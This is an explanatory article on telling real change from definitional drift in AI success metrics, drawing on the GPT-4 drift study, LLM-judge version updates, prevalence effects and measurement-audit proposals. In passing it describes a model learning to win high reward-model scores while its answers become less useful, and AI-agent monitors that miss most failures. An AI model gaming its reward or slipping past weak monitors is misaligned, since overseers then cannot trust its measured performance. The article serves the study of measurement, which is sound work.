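# Telling Real Change from Definitional Drift in an AI System's Own Success Metrics

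## Why a success metric can move when the world has not

A success metric is the number a system uses to decide whether it is doing well, such as the share of posts it labels harmful or the average quality score of its answers. The metric should track a construct, the real-world thing somebody cares about, like harm or quality. A scoring rule turns each case into a label or a score. The rule may be a written definition, a person, or a language model that scores an AI system's output (called a judge). Here, the scoring rule means the rule as people or machines apply it, which can differ from the rule on paper. When the scoring rule changes, the metric moves too, even if the construct has not changed. Crime and health statisticians have dealt with this problem for decades. It is more acute for AI systems because one system can now do the sorting, the counting and the responding.

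### A drop that was mostly punctuation

In July 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published a comparison of the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. One of their tests used 50 easy programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site with an automatic checker that runs each submitted program against a set of test cases. The prompt told the models to produce only code, and the researchers submitted each answer to the checker unedited. The share of GPT-4's answers that the checker accepted fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, and GPT-3.5's share fell from 22% to 2%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* recounts that some news reports declared that ChatGPT was becoming stupider.

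Most of GPT-4's drop came from a formatting change. The June version had started to put triple quotation marks before and after its code, which chat windows use to display programs neatly. The marks are not valid Python, so the checker rejected programs that would otherwise have run. In a revised version of the study, the researchers also scored the answers after removing everything that was not code. GPT-4 then passed 52% of the problems in March and 70% in June, an improvement of 18 points, while the original metric had fallen by 42. GPT-3.5, scored the same way, went from 46% to 48%.

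Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton had already disputed the conclusion that GPT-4 was getting worse. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* they distinguished a model's capability (what it can do under some prompt) from its behaviour (what it does under a particular one), and found no evidence that capability had declined. They were wrong to say that the study never evaluated whether the code was correct, since the revised text defines success as a program that is valid Python and passes LeetCode's tests. The formatting also mattered to some users, because the prompt had asked for code only, and software that fed the model's answer straight into another program would have broken in June. GPT-4 therefore got better at solving easy problems and worse at returning text that a machine can run unedited. Whether that makes it a worse model depends on which ability one wants to measure.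 Zou told Scientific American that it is very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

The dispute over the study's mathematics test was about which numbers it included. The original version asked the models whether 500 numbers were prime, and all 500 were. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 had almost always guessed "prime" in March and almost always guessed "composite" in June, so a test made only of primes recorded a change in the default guess as a collapse in accuracy. The revised study added its own 500 composites and still recorded a fall, from 84% to 51%. The choice of composites probably explains this. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30, whereas Chen, Zaharia and Zou sampled from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000. More than half of those are even, and the March model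 could recognise even numbers. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed construct validity, meaning whether a measure tracks what it should, among the hard problems in evaluating language models.

### When one system defines, counts and acts

The ChatGPT episode was resolved fairly quickly because people checked the number before acting on it. Outsiders reran the tests, and the researchers rescored the answers. Suppose instead that a moderation system runs without such checks. It uses a model to label posts as harmful, computes the harmful share each week, and removes posts more aggressively whenever the share rises. If an update makes the labelling model stricter, the share rises and the system removes posts more aggressively, even though they are no worse than last week's. This is escalation, meaning stronger, wider or costlier action triggered by a metric that seems to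 show that earlier action failed. If the update makes the model more lenient, the share falls and the system eases off, even though the problem is as large as before.

Such a system has no independent check on its metric. A hospital whose infection rate jumps can ask the laboratory whether it has changed its test, but in the moderation example a single instrument supplies the evidence of both the problem and the cure. Such systems already exist. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) points to autonomous research systems that revise their proposals against a judge's scores. The same paper treats each version of a judge as a separate measurement function, so upgrading the judge changes the instrument. These changes are common and not small. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version updates of models that mark essays, and all five changed how severely the model marked. *Who Drifted*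 (2026) describes how the error compounds when a monitoring process treats its judge as ground truth, because a change in the judge can then set off a confident alarm about the system under test.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) calls a measurement blind to a failure if it produces the same values during the failure as in normal operation and no other signal flags the difference. The paper separates incidental blindness, where a monitor that nobody installed would have caught the failure, from structural blindness, where no available signal could have. Most changes in a scoring rule seem to cause incidental blindness, since rescoring some old cases would reveal them. The blindness becomes structural once somebody deletes the old cases and retires the old model. The definition doesn't cover false alarms, which a changing rule produces as easily as it hides failures.

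Two terms keep the possibilities apart. Real change is a change in the metric that would appear even if the scoring rule had stayed fixed. Definitional drift is a change in how the rule would label or score the same cases, whether somebody announced it or nobody noticed. Where drift enters a time series, statisticians speak of a break in series, because the figures on either side are no longer directly comparable. (Psychologists state the ideal as measurement invariance: cases with the same true level have the same expected score, whatever the group or date.)

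### Splitting a change in two

Let x stand for a kind of case, P(x) for the share of all cases that are of that kind, and D(x) for the chance that the scoring rule counts such a case. The metric is the sum of P(x) × D(x) over all kinds of case. Write 0 for the early period and 1 for the late one. The change in the metric is then

M₁ − M₀ = Σ (P₁ − P₀) D₀ + Σ P₁ (D₁ − D₀)

The sum containing P₁ − P₀ is the real part of the change, since it holds the old rule fixed while the mix of cases moves. The sum containing D₁ − D₀ is the definitional part, which keeps the late cases as they are and replaces the old rule with the new one. The two parts add up to exactly the total change, because the term Σ P₁D₀ (late cases, old rule) cancels when the sums are multiplied out.

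Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, trace this kind of split to the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa, who asked in 1955 how much of the gap between two populations' death rates came from their make-up by age, sex and race, and how much from different death rates within each of those groups. In that setting, researchers usually want to isolate the differences in rates within groups by removing the effect of make-up. With a scoring rule, they instead want to isolate the change in the mix of cases by removing the effect of changes in how often each kind is counted.

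This method can be applied first to the GPT-4 figures, with the program inside each answer as the case. In March, 52% of the programs were correct, and the checker accepted all of those. In June, 70% were correct, but the checker accepted only 10% of all programs, or one in seven of the correct ones. The real part of the change is a gain of 18 points (70 − 52) and the definitional part is a loss of 60 (10 − 70), which together give the fall of 42.

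If the case is instead defined as the whole answer, including the quotation marks, then the entire fall of 42 points counts as real. The checker would have rejected an answer with those marks in March as well, so D has not changed. The arithmetic is correct under either definition, but the formula doesn't determine what makes two cases the same. Somebody has to decide that, and the decision is about the construct.

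A smaller example shows how a trend can reverse. A system handles 1,000 cases in an early period and 1,000 in a late one, and between the two its scoring rule becomes broader. The four possible counts are:

| | Early period | Late period |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 50 | 40 |
| New rule | 75 | 60 |

The system applied the old rule to the early cases and the new rule to the late ones, so its records show only a rise from 50 to 60, or 20%. But the problem shrank by 20% under either rule, from 50 to 40 under the old one and from 75 to 60 under the new one. Applying the new rule to the early cases, which gives 75, or the old rule to the late cases, which gives 40, is enough to expose the false trend. Scoring the same cases under both rules is called dual coding.

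The choice of base determines how much of the reported rise of 10 comes from each source. With the early period as base, as in the formula above, the real part is 40 − 50 = −10 and the definitional part is 60 − 40 = +20. With the late period as base, the real part is 60 − 75 = −15 and the definitional part is 75 − 50 = +25. The real part is larger in the second case because the new rule counts 50% more cases, so the same 20% fall removes more of them. Oaxaca and Sierminska set out Kitagawa's ways of handling this. One is to average the two bases, which here gives −12.5 and +22.5. Another is to report the overlap as a third, interaction term, which gives −10 for the cases, +25 for the rule and −5 for the interaction. Any of these choices is acceptable if the analyst states it and uses it consistently.

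The choice of base is harmless in this example because the count falls under both rules. It does so because the new count is 1.5 times the old one in both periods (official statisticians call that figure a comparability ratio). Suppose instead that the new rule had counted 55 early cases and 60 late ones. The problem would have shrunk by 20% under the old rule and grown by 9% under the new one. Changing the base would not resolve this difference, because the two rules would be measuring different things, and somebody would have to decide which of them the metric was meant to track.

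### Why rare problems are most exposed

A change in the scoring rule need not be large to swamp a real trend, provided the thing it counts is rare. Let p be the true prevalence. A rule's sensitivity is the share of genuine cases that it counts, and its specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves out. Then

metric = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses the same formula for a judge that marks answers right or wrong.

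In a hypothetical set of 10,000 posts, 5% are harmful. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 450 of the 500 harmful posts and 95 of the 9,500 harmless ones, so the metric, the share of posts flagged, is 5.45%. Months later, only 2% of 10,000 posts are harmful. The judge still has 90% sensitivity, but its specificity has slipped to 96%, so it flags 180 of the 200 harmful posts and 392 of the 9,800 harmless ones. The metric rises to 5.72% even though the share of harmful posts has fallen by more than half. Had the specificity stayed at 99%, the metric would have fallen to 2.78%. About 83% of the flagged posts were harmful in the early period, compared with about 31% in the late period.

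When a problem is rare, nearly all the cases a judge reviews don't have it, and each of those could produce a false alarm. At a prevalence of 2%, losing one point of specificity therefore adds 0.98 points to the metric, while losing one point of sensitivity subtracts only 0.02. A small rise in the judge's false-positive rate moves the trend about 49 times as much as an equal rise in its false-negative rate.

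*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the threshold at which the bias changes direction. The raw figure overstates the true rate when that rate is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity). This threshold is about 9% for the early judge in the example and about 29% for the late one, so both judges' raw figures overstate a true rate of 2%. Lee and colleagues conclude that some reported improvements in AI research may reflect judging errors rather than better models.

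Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. It inverts the formula by adding the specificity to the metric, subtracting 1, and dividing the result by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. With the late judge's true error rates, this turns 5.72% back into 2%. But an operator who measured the judge only once, at the start, would still be using a specificity of 99% and would get 5.3%. The corrected series would then rise from 5% to 5.3%, which is still the wrong direction, and the statistical adjustment would make it look more credible.

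The correction for a model's classification errors can depend on very few mistakes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar, and checked it against 164 pairs with known answers. The model got 61 of the 70 similar pairs right and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, a specificity of 96.8%. False alarms alone could therefore account for any apparent similarity rate below 3.2%, and the paper sets the corrected estimate to zero in that range. That threshold is based on only three mistakes, and one more or one fewer would have moved it by about a percentage point, which is a large change if the true rate is 2%. The paper also lists as a limitation its assumption that the error rates hold constant across all 65,704 pairs the model later classified.

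That kind of assumption failed in a case study by Fiedler, which used questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for another, at least in biology. Applying a single set of error rates to both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler compares two models at one time, but the same algebra applies to one system in two different months.

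A judge can also err by missing most of what it should catch. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions and found a sensitivity of about 0.2, meaning it caught roughly a fifth of the cases it should have flagged. In one part of the data the judge flagged nothing, which would look like success on a dashboard, and no correction can recover the true rate when every result is zero.

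### What definitional drift is not

Sampling noise also moves a metric when the world has not changed. In the table of four counts, with 1,000 cases in each period, chance alone gives the difference between the two recorded counts a standard error of about 10, so a rise from 50 to 60 is not statistically significant. Noise shrinks relative to the counts as data accumulate. With 100,000 cases in each period, the same rates give counts of 5,000 and 6,000, a difference of nearly ten standard errors. The trend is still false because the system's own rule created it, and the additional data only make the system more certain of it.

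Repeating a measurement helps separate a real change in a model from randomness in its answers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked GPT-3.5 the same set of opinion questions twice, and 2.8% of the answers changed for the March version and 7% for the June version. Between the March and June versions, 27% of the answers changed, far more than the models' randomness would explain.

Gaming happens when a person or a training process raises the number without improving what it is meant to measure. Bajaj gives the example of a model that learns to get high scores from a reward model, the component that scores its answers during training, while its answers become less useful to people. The scoring rule may stay the same while the mix of cases shifts towards those it overrates. Scoring old cases again would then show no drift, and the two-part split would count the whole gain as real. This limits the method,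 because a change that remains under a fixed rule is real only to the extent that the rule tracks the construct. Definitional drift, by contrast, requires no motive or pressure on the metric, and a routine software update can cause it.

Machine learning has its own terms for drift, which overlap confusingly with the ones used here. Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain?*, define data drift as a change in the inputs, P(X), while the relation between inputs and correct labels stays the same. Concept drift is a change in that relation, P(y|X), so that the same input now has a different correct label. They add that other authors use the terms interchangeably or call both concept drift. The literature also calls a change in P(y|X) "real drift", and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that detecting it typically requires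 labelled data. This term is easily confused with real change in a metric, which more often comes from a shift in P(X).

The deeper difference is that the concept-drift literature treats y as the truth, whereas in definitional drift the facts stay the same and the labeller changes. In concept drift, a message that was harmless last year may be part of a known fraud today, and a classifier has to learn the new fact. *TRACE* (Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual detectors as relying on a continuous stream of ground-truth labels to compute an error rate, and raising an alarm when that rate climbs. If those labels come from a judge and the judge changes, the detector still registers a change in P(y|X). It cannot distinguish a new kind of fraud from a change in the judge, and the usual remedy, retraining on the latest labels, would teach the classifier to reproduce the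 judge's new labelling.

Error rates can mislead even when the labels are sound. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, point out that accuracy and similar scores move whenever the prevalence of a class moves, even if the classifier is no better or worse, and that this can trigger needless adaptation or hide a real failure. They propose tracking sensitivity and specificity separately, since for a two-class classifier neither depends on how common each class is, as long as the cases within each class stay similar in kind. Their detector, which uses both measures, raised no excess false alarms when only the prevalence changed. Tracking both would also have revealed the slipping judge in the harmful-posts example at once. But measuring them requires cases that someone has labelled correctly without relying on the judge,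 and a system that does all its own labelling has none.

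## When the model that does the scoring is replaced

A judge is a scoring rule with several parts, and an operator can change any of them while the outputs being scored stay the same. The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and they change whenever the operator moves to a new model or version. The prompt is the text that tells the model what to do, and it usually includes a rubric that lists the criteria and a scale that sets the range of scores. Editing a few lines of the prompt can change scores as much as replacing the weights, though new weights attract the most attention.

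### Changing the prompt, rubric or scale

Yuchen Zhu documented an extreme case in *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. Zhu had ChatGPT score eight answers written by Google's Gemini under three successive versions of a judge prompt. The mean score went from 0 out of 10 to 8 and then to 10. Under the first version, ChatGPT failed all eight answers for lacking a required three-part structure, and under the later versions it failed none. The sample is tiny, but the answers were the same each time, so the change came from the scoring. The change in scoring also weakens another of the paper's results, that models broke the required structure in 34 of 48 answers when their instructions only implied it and in 8 of 48 when the instructions spelled it out. The eight answers appear to be among those 34, so the gap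 would have been smaller under either of the later judge prompts. Zhu advises operators to fix the version of the judge prompt and never to pool scores from different versions.

Rewordings that keep the meaning also change verdicts. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models five wordings of the same instructions, across 12 datasets. In one wording, for example, the models judged whether a reply was understandable, and in another whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". Agreement was measured with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Repeating an identical prompt gave a kappa of 0.89. Rewording it lowered the average to 0.40 according to the paper's main table, or 0.24 according to its text. Being easy to comprehend is arguably a higher bar than being understandable, so some of the disagreement may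 reflect a real difference in the question. But human annotators given the same rewordings still reached 0.80.

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) found a more modest effect. They tested 25 judges on 880 items and subtracted each judge's disagreement with itself on an unchanged prompt. After this correction, rewording still reduced agreement on all four tasks, but by a practically meaningful amount on only two. The loss was greatest when judges had to rate coherence from 1 to 5. Individual verdicts can flip in both directions and cancel out in an average, so low agreement doesn't by itself mean that a success metric has moved.

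Changing the rubric can change a judge's scores a lot or surprisingly little. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, asking for one overall mark instead of marks on five criteria shifted scores for the same essays by up to 0.79 standard deviations in one direction for some judges and up to 0.41 in the opposite direction for others. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criterion, which should have reversed every verdict, but only 16.8% of verdicts changed in the cases involving the model Gemma and 32.2% in those involving LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some of them may have been faulty. Even so, an operator who announces a new definition can't assume that the judge is applying it.

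The grading scale matters mostly when the question is subjective. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models score the same items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, and converted all the scores to a common range. Agreement between the scales, where 1 is perfect, was about 0.94 to 0.96 for sentence similarity, toxicity and moral choices, but it was 0.74 for open-ended answers. The models ran at a setting that adds randomness, so part of that shortfall is probably noise.

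Small edits such as typos and synonyms can reasonably be used to test how stable one judge is. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that reordering the rubric or reframing the task effectively creates a new instrument, which needs its own test.

### New weights, same proposals

Isolating the effect of new weights requires keeping everything else fixed. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Guijia Zhang and Harry Yang compared an older and a newer version of each of three openly downloadable models, using the same prompt and settings. They registered their main tests before collecting the scores. The models scored 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions. Human reviewers had already rated each proposal's soundness and identified its flaws. Forty-eight proposals (12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 unselected) served as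 anchors, which are fixed cases for checking whether a scoring rule has changed. The other 300 formed the pool.

| Version change | Mean shift on anchors (SD) | Mean shift on pool (SD) | Separation of clean from flawed anchors | Change in top-30% selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 → 3.92 | 39% |
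| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 | 59% |

Gemma's shift on the pool is small enough to be consistent with no shift. Mistral's mean is misleading because Mistral 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score. A dashboard with only the average would have shown a moderate rise in quality, even though the judge had almost stopped distinguishing between proposals.

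Some of the turnover in the top 30% is ordinary noise. When either version of Qwen scored the pool twice, roughly a quarter of its selection changed. Switching to the new version added turnover beyond such noise: 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Those figures come from a later analysis in the paper, which implies a total of about 34% for Mistral instead of 59%. Neither total is very informative, because 86% of pairs of proposals have tied scores under Mistral 3.2 and the selection therefore depends heavily on how the software breaks ties.

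### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang describe these changes with a simple model of how a judge turns a proposal into a score:

s = g(w · z + b)

Here z lists the judge's assessments of the proposal on separate criteria, such as soundness, evidence and novelty. The weights w set how much each criterion counts, and are separate from the model's own billions of weights. The judge sums the weighted assessments, adds an offset b, and converts the total into a score with the function g, which always rises but may be steep or nearly flat.

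If only b changes, the origin of the scale moves, so all the scores go up or down together and the ranking stays the same. Qwen's change was mostly of this type. If w changes direction, the criteria count in different proportions and some pairs of proposals swap places, as with Gemma. If g becomes nearly flat, the judge loses resolution and gives different proposals almost the same score, as with Mistral.

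Mistral 3.2's collapse affected only the final score. The model still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it to list defects without giving a score, it listed more for flawed anchors than for clean ones. Anyone spot-checking the explanations would probably have found nothing wrong. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, although it made little difference to Mistral 3.1. Mistral 3.2 didn't collapse on a separate set of 48 pieces of code. The failure therefore depended on the combination of weights, prompt and subject matter, and a test of the model on another task could have missed it.

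The equation is an idealisation, because nobody can observe z or w directly. It also assumes that both versions read a proposal in the same way and differ only in how they score it. The paper's evidence casts some doubt on this assumption. Another language model compared the two versions' explanations for proposals whose scores moved by at least a point, and found them the same in substance in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. In most of the remaining cases, the two versions cited different defects.

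### Whether the new judge simply knows more

A newer model might score differently because it has more information, perhaps including the published papers that grew out of the proposals. In that case, giving both versions the same information should bring their scores closer together. Zhang and Yang tested this with Qwen and Gemma by attaching a packet of neutral facts to each proposal, such as which algorithm it would modify and which datasets it would use. They also tested placebo packets, which contained only general statements about the research area.

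The real facts closed the gap between versions by only 0.06 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the data rule out an effect of 0.143 or more. The placebo packets moved the gap at least as much, so the small effect seems to come from attaching a packet, whatever it contains.

They also tried defect certificates, which listed the flaws reviewers had identified in a proposal. The placebo was a certificate from a different proposal, matched for length and style. The main test was inconclusive. An exploratory comparison with the placebo looked promising, but a replication on Mistral found no effect, though with only 33 flawed proposals it could easily have missed a moderate one. The placebo certificates lowered the scores of clean proposals under both versions of Qwen and Gemma. The drop was about three times as large for the old Qwen as for the new one (0.95 points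 against 0.30), so an update can also change how easily irrelevant criticism sways a judge.

These experiments make missing background facts an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out missing expertise. The fact packets touched on only about 5% of the flaws that reviewers had verified, and the certificates on about 29%. Prior exposure to the proposals may be a partial cause. The new Qwen correctly identified 29% of the proposals it was asked about, compared with 12% for the old one, and the gap between versions was larger on recognised proposals. But those proposals were also older and better rated, which could explain the larger gap.

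### Why correcting the average repairs only one failure

The obvious correction after an update is to score some cases with both versions and subtract the average difference. This works if the update shifted all scores by the same amount. *LLM Judges as Raters* gives an example from Brazilian school essays marked out of 1,000, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 did. On a chart of pupils' progress, that would look like a serious decline. Calibrating each version against 100 essays with human marks removed the false decline almost entirely.

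The repair fails when the new model ranks cases in a different order. Suppose proposal A scores 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and proposal B scores 4 and 8. A judge that weighs the two criteria equally gives both proposals a 6. A new version that puts three quarters of the weight on soundness gives A a 7 and B a 5. The average is still 6, so there is no shift to subtract. No formula can convert the old scores to the new ones either, because it would have to turn the same 6 into both a 7 and a 5. Zhang and Yang prove more generally that, given a sufficiently varied set of cases, a single increasing conversion from old scores to new ones exists only if the criteria keep the same relative weights.

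In practice, even the average gap was hard to correct. A straight-line conversion fitted on 24 anchors widened the average gap on other proposals for both Qwen and Gemma. Part of the problem was that the old Gemma had scored all the anchors within a two-point range, which left too little variation to fit a slope. Refitting on 80 proposals from the pool typically removed 81% of the average gap for Qwen but only 25% for Gemma.

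The same kind of conversion, fitted on the whole pool, reduced the spread of the differences on individual proposals by less than 8% for either model. That finding is weaker for Qwen than it looks, because Qwen's differences were barely repeatable and much of their spread must be noise, while Gemma's were highly repeatable. Compared with its predecessor, Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the top third.

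This pattern is dangerous for a success metric because the right correction depends on the mix of cases. Suppose an operator adds back the 0.11 by which Gemma 4 was stricter on the pool as a whole. If the weakest third of proposals later disappears, the new judge is about 0.3 more lenient than the old one on the rest. The corrected scores would then be about 0.4 too high by the old standard, and the metric would exaggerate a real improvement.

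Gemma 4 was nonetheless the better judge, because its scores tracked the reviewers' soundness ratings more closely than those of the other five models in the study. A better judge can rank the same items in a different order, which means its scores aren't comparable with the old judge's. An operator may have good reasons to adopt such a judge but would still have to mark a break in series on the day of the switch.

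Correcting a judge's scores cannot restore resolution the judge has lost. When 93% of cases share a score, adding a constant changes that score but leaves the cases tied.

### An audit before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose finding out which failure has occurred before the new judge scores anything that matters. The audit takes about 200 calls to the judges on anchors from the system's own field, including some that are known to be clean and some known to be flawed. It asks three questions in a set order:

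| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the judge lost resolution? | More than half the scores on one value, or clean and flawed anchors less than 0.30 SD apart | Withhold the new judge |
| Has the order changed? | The two versions agree on rankings less than either agrees with itself on a repeat | Rescore the cases, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the origin moved? | The versions disagree on whether to accept more than 10% of the anchors | Calibrate on the anchors |

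They call the thresholds a proposal because they set them by convention and formalised them after much of the data had been collected. They then tested the thresholds on two pairs of commercial models that they hadn't used to set them. On the anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, and the stronger tier of DeepSeek's v4 model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than the cheaper one. The audit found no collapse in either pair and recommended calibration for both.

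Those trials used only the thresholds for collapse and for disagreement about acceptance. The ranking test looks too sensitive. Rankings from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 correlated at 0.85, while repeated runs of the same version correlated at 0.89 and 0.92. Applied literally, the test would have required rescoring instead of calibration. It would also have flagged all three of the open models, including Qwen, whose change Zhang and Yang regard as mainly one of origin. Two different models will rarely agree on rankings as closely as repeated runs of one model do, so a usable test probably needs to set a minimum difference.

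Anchors can also give the wrong size for a shift. They overstated Gemma's and understated GPT's, which was 0.73 standard deviations on the pool. The two GPT versions disagreed about acceptance on 12.5% of the anchors but on 33% of the pool, and calibration reduced the pool disagreement only to 19%. Zhang and Yang recommend a larger check whenever a result falls near a threshold, and a new audit for each field where the judge will be used. They estimate that about 24 well-chosen anchors are enough for a healthy judge. Counting how many scores share one value detects a collapse more reliably than measuring the separation of clean from flawed anchors, which flagged Mistral in only about half of their resampling trials. The audit covers the moment of replacement, while *Who Drifted* covers continuous monitoring.

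### Are newer judges better, or harsher?

Replacing the judge model breaks the series of scores and may not make the scoring more accurate. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. They checked the verdicts against reference labels on four datasets, and on three of them tested whether each increase in size or new release brought a significant gain. After correction for multiple tests, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters did, and only on two datasets. On one of those, LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. No step between MiniMax releases made a significant difference. On a third dataset, PandaLM, the largest Qwen3 was no more accurate than the smallest.

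Yang and colleagues conclude that judge upgrades are not interchangeable. Their MiniMax result doesn't show that the releases give the same verdicts, because two judges that are each right 86% of the time can disagree on up to 28% of cases if they make different mistakes. Better judges also still have biases. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 14.7% of MiniMax-M2.7's verdicts on LLMBar, compared with 32% for the smallest Qwen3. Combining several verdicts from the same judge barely helped, because it tended to repeat its mistakes.

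Accuracy on paired comparisons also doesn't measure harshness, since a judge that only picks a winner gives no marks. Newer judges are not always stricter, although Zhang and Yang report that people commonly expect them to be and plan accordingly. Of Zhang and Yang's five pairs, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek became more lenient, GPT became stricter, and Gemma's direction was unclear. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the change from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 raised essay marks by 45 points out of 1,000, and the change from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised them by 125. Marks fell by 133 points from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, by 71 from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4, and by 19 from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6. Across the two studies, five changes were towards leniency, four were towards strictness and one was unclear. Ten pairs are too few to estimate how often each direction occurs, and the DeepSeek pair is a change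 of tier, not of generation.

The same update can make a model harsher on one task and more lenient on another. Sonnet 4.6 was much harsher than 4.5 on the Brazilian essays but slightly more lenient on average across four sets of English essays, where it marked 18% of the score range below human markers, compared with 22% for 4.5. Qwen's shift towards leniency on research proposals was almost absent on computer code.

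Zhang and Yang suggest that whether a new judge looks more lenient or stricter depends on where the old one was wrong. The old Qwen had scored clean proposals too low, so a better version looked more lenient. The old Gemma had scored flawed proposals too high, so a better version looked stricter on the anchors. An operator can't tell which applies without cases of known quality. Someone who guessed that the new Qwen would be 0.3 standard deviations harsher, and raised its scores to compensate, would have roughly doubled the false improvement.

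## When standards shift with the cases being judged

A scoring rule can also change when nobody replaces the judge or edits its instructions, because some judges' standards depend on the cases they have recently seen. For these judges, the mix of cases affects the rule, although the formula that splits a change in a metric into two parts treats them as separate. A real fall in a problem can then cause definitional drift that hides part of the fall.

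### Blue dots, threatening faces and unethical proposals

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed in seven experiments on Harvard students that people's standards can shift with the cases they judge. In the first experiment, 21 students judged 1,000 dots, one at a time, as blue or not blue. The dots ranged in small steps from very purple to very blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other group, the blue half supplied 50% of the first 200 dots, then 40%, 28% and 16% over the next 150, and only 6% of the last 650. The first group judged each colour the same way at the end as at the start, while the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

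The same thing happened with more complex concepts. In one experiment, 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were a threat, and as threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% of the total, the students began to see neutral faces as threatening. In another, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. When clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones, such as a proposal to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. The effect reversed when blue dots became more common, and students stopped calling some borderline dots blue.

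Students' judgments shifted even when the researchers told them in advance that blue dots would become rarer, and the shift was about as large when the blue dots disappeared suddenly as when they dwindled. In an experiment with 91 students, the researchers asked some to judge a colour the same way each time they saw it. They gave others the same instruction and offered them a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent. The instruction alone didn't reduce the shift, which measured 22.0 on the study's statistical scale with no instruction and 27.8 with it. With both the instruction and the bonus, the shift was 15.3, about 30% smaller than with neither. Each group had only about 23 students. Few of them could win the bonus, so a stronger incentive might reduce the shift further.

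Levari and colleagues suggest that social problems may seem intractable partly because people see more of them as they become less common. Their experiments support the narrower claim that people count more of the *same* cases. That would make a metric fall too slowly, but not necessarily rise. Which happens depends on why the boundary moves.

### Why the boundary moves

One explanation is that people judge each case relative to the others they have seen. Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s, describes such a judgement as a weighted average:

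J = wR + (1 − w)F

R is the position of a case between the lowest and highest cases seen, F is the share of cases seen that rank below it, and w is the weight on R relative to F. Suppose a dot's colour runs from 0 (most purple) to 1 (most blue), R and F count equally, so J is their average, and a person calls a dot blue when J exceeds one half. At first the dots are evenly spread, so the boundary is at 0.5 and the person calls half of them blue. Once only 6% of dots come from the blue half, a dot at 0.35 still has an R of 0.35, but its F is now 0.66 because 66% of dots are more purple. Its J is just over one half, so the person calls it blue. The person now calls about 35% of dots blue, compared with 6% under the original boundary.

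In this example the metric falls from 50% to 35% when it should have fallen to 6%. A person who judged purely by rank (w = 0) would always call the bluer half of the dots blue, so the metric would never move. This kind of relative judgement can flatten a decline, but it can reverse one only if the most extreme cases stop appearing. Suppose that 10% of cases have a severity of 10, 40% have a severity of 2 and the rest have none. With equal weights, only the most severe cases count. If those cases become harmless, the cases with a severity of 2 become the worst and start to count, so the metric rises from 10% to 40%.

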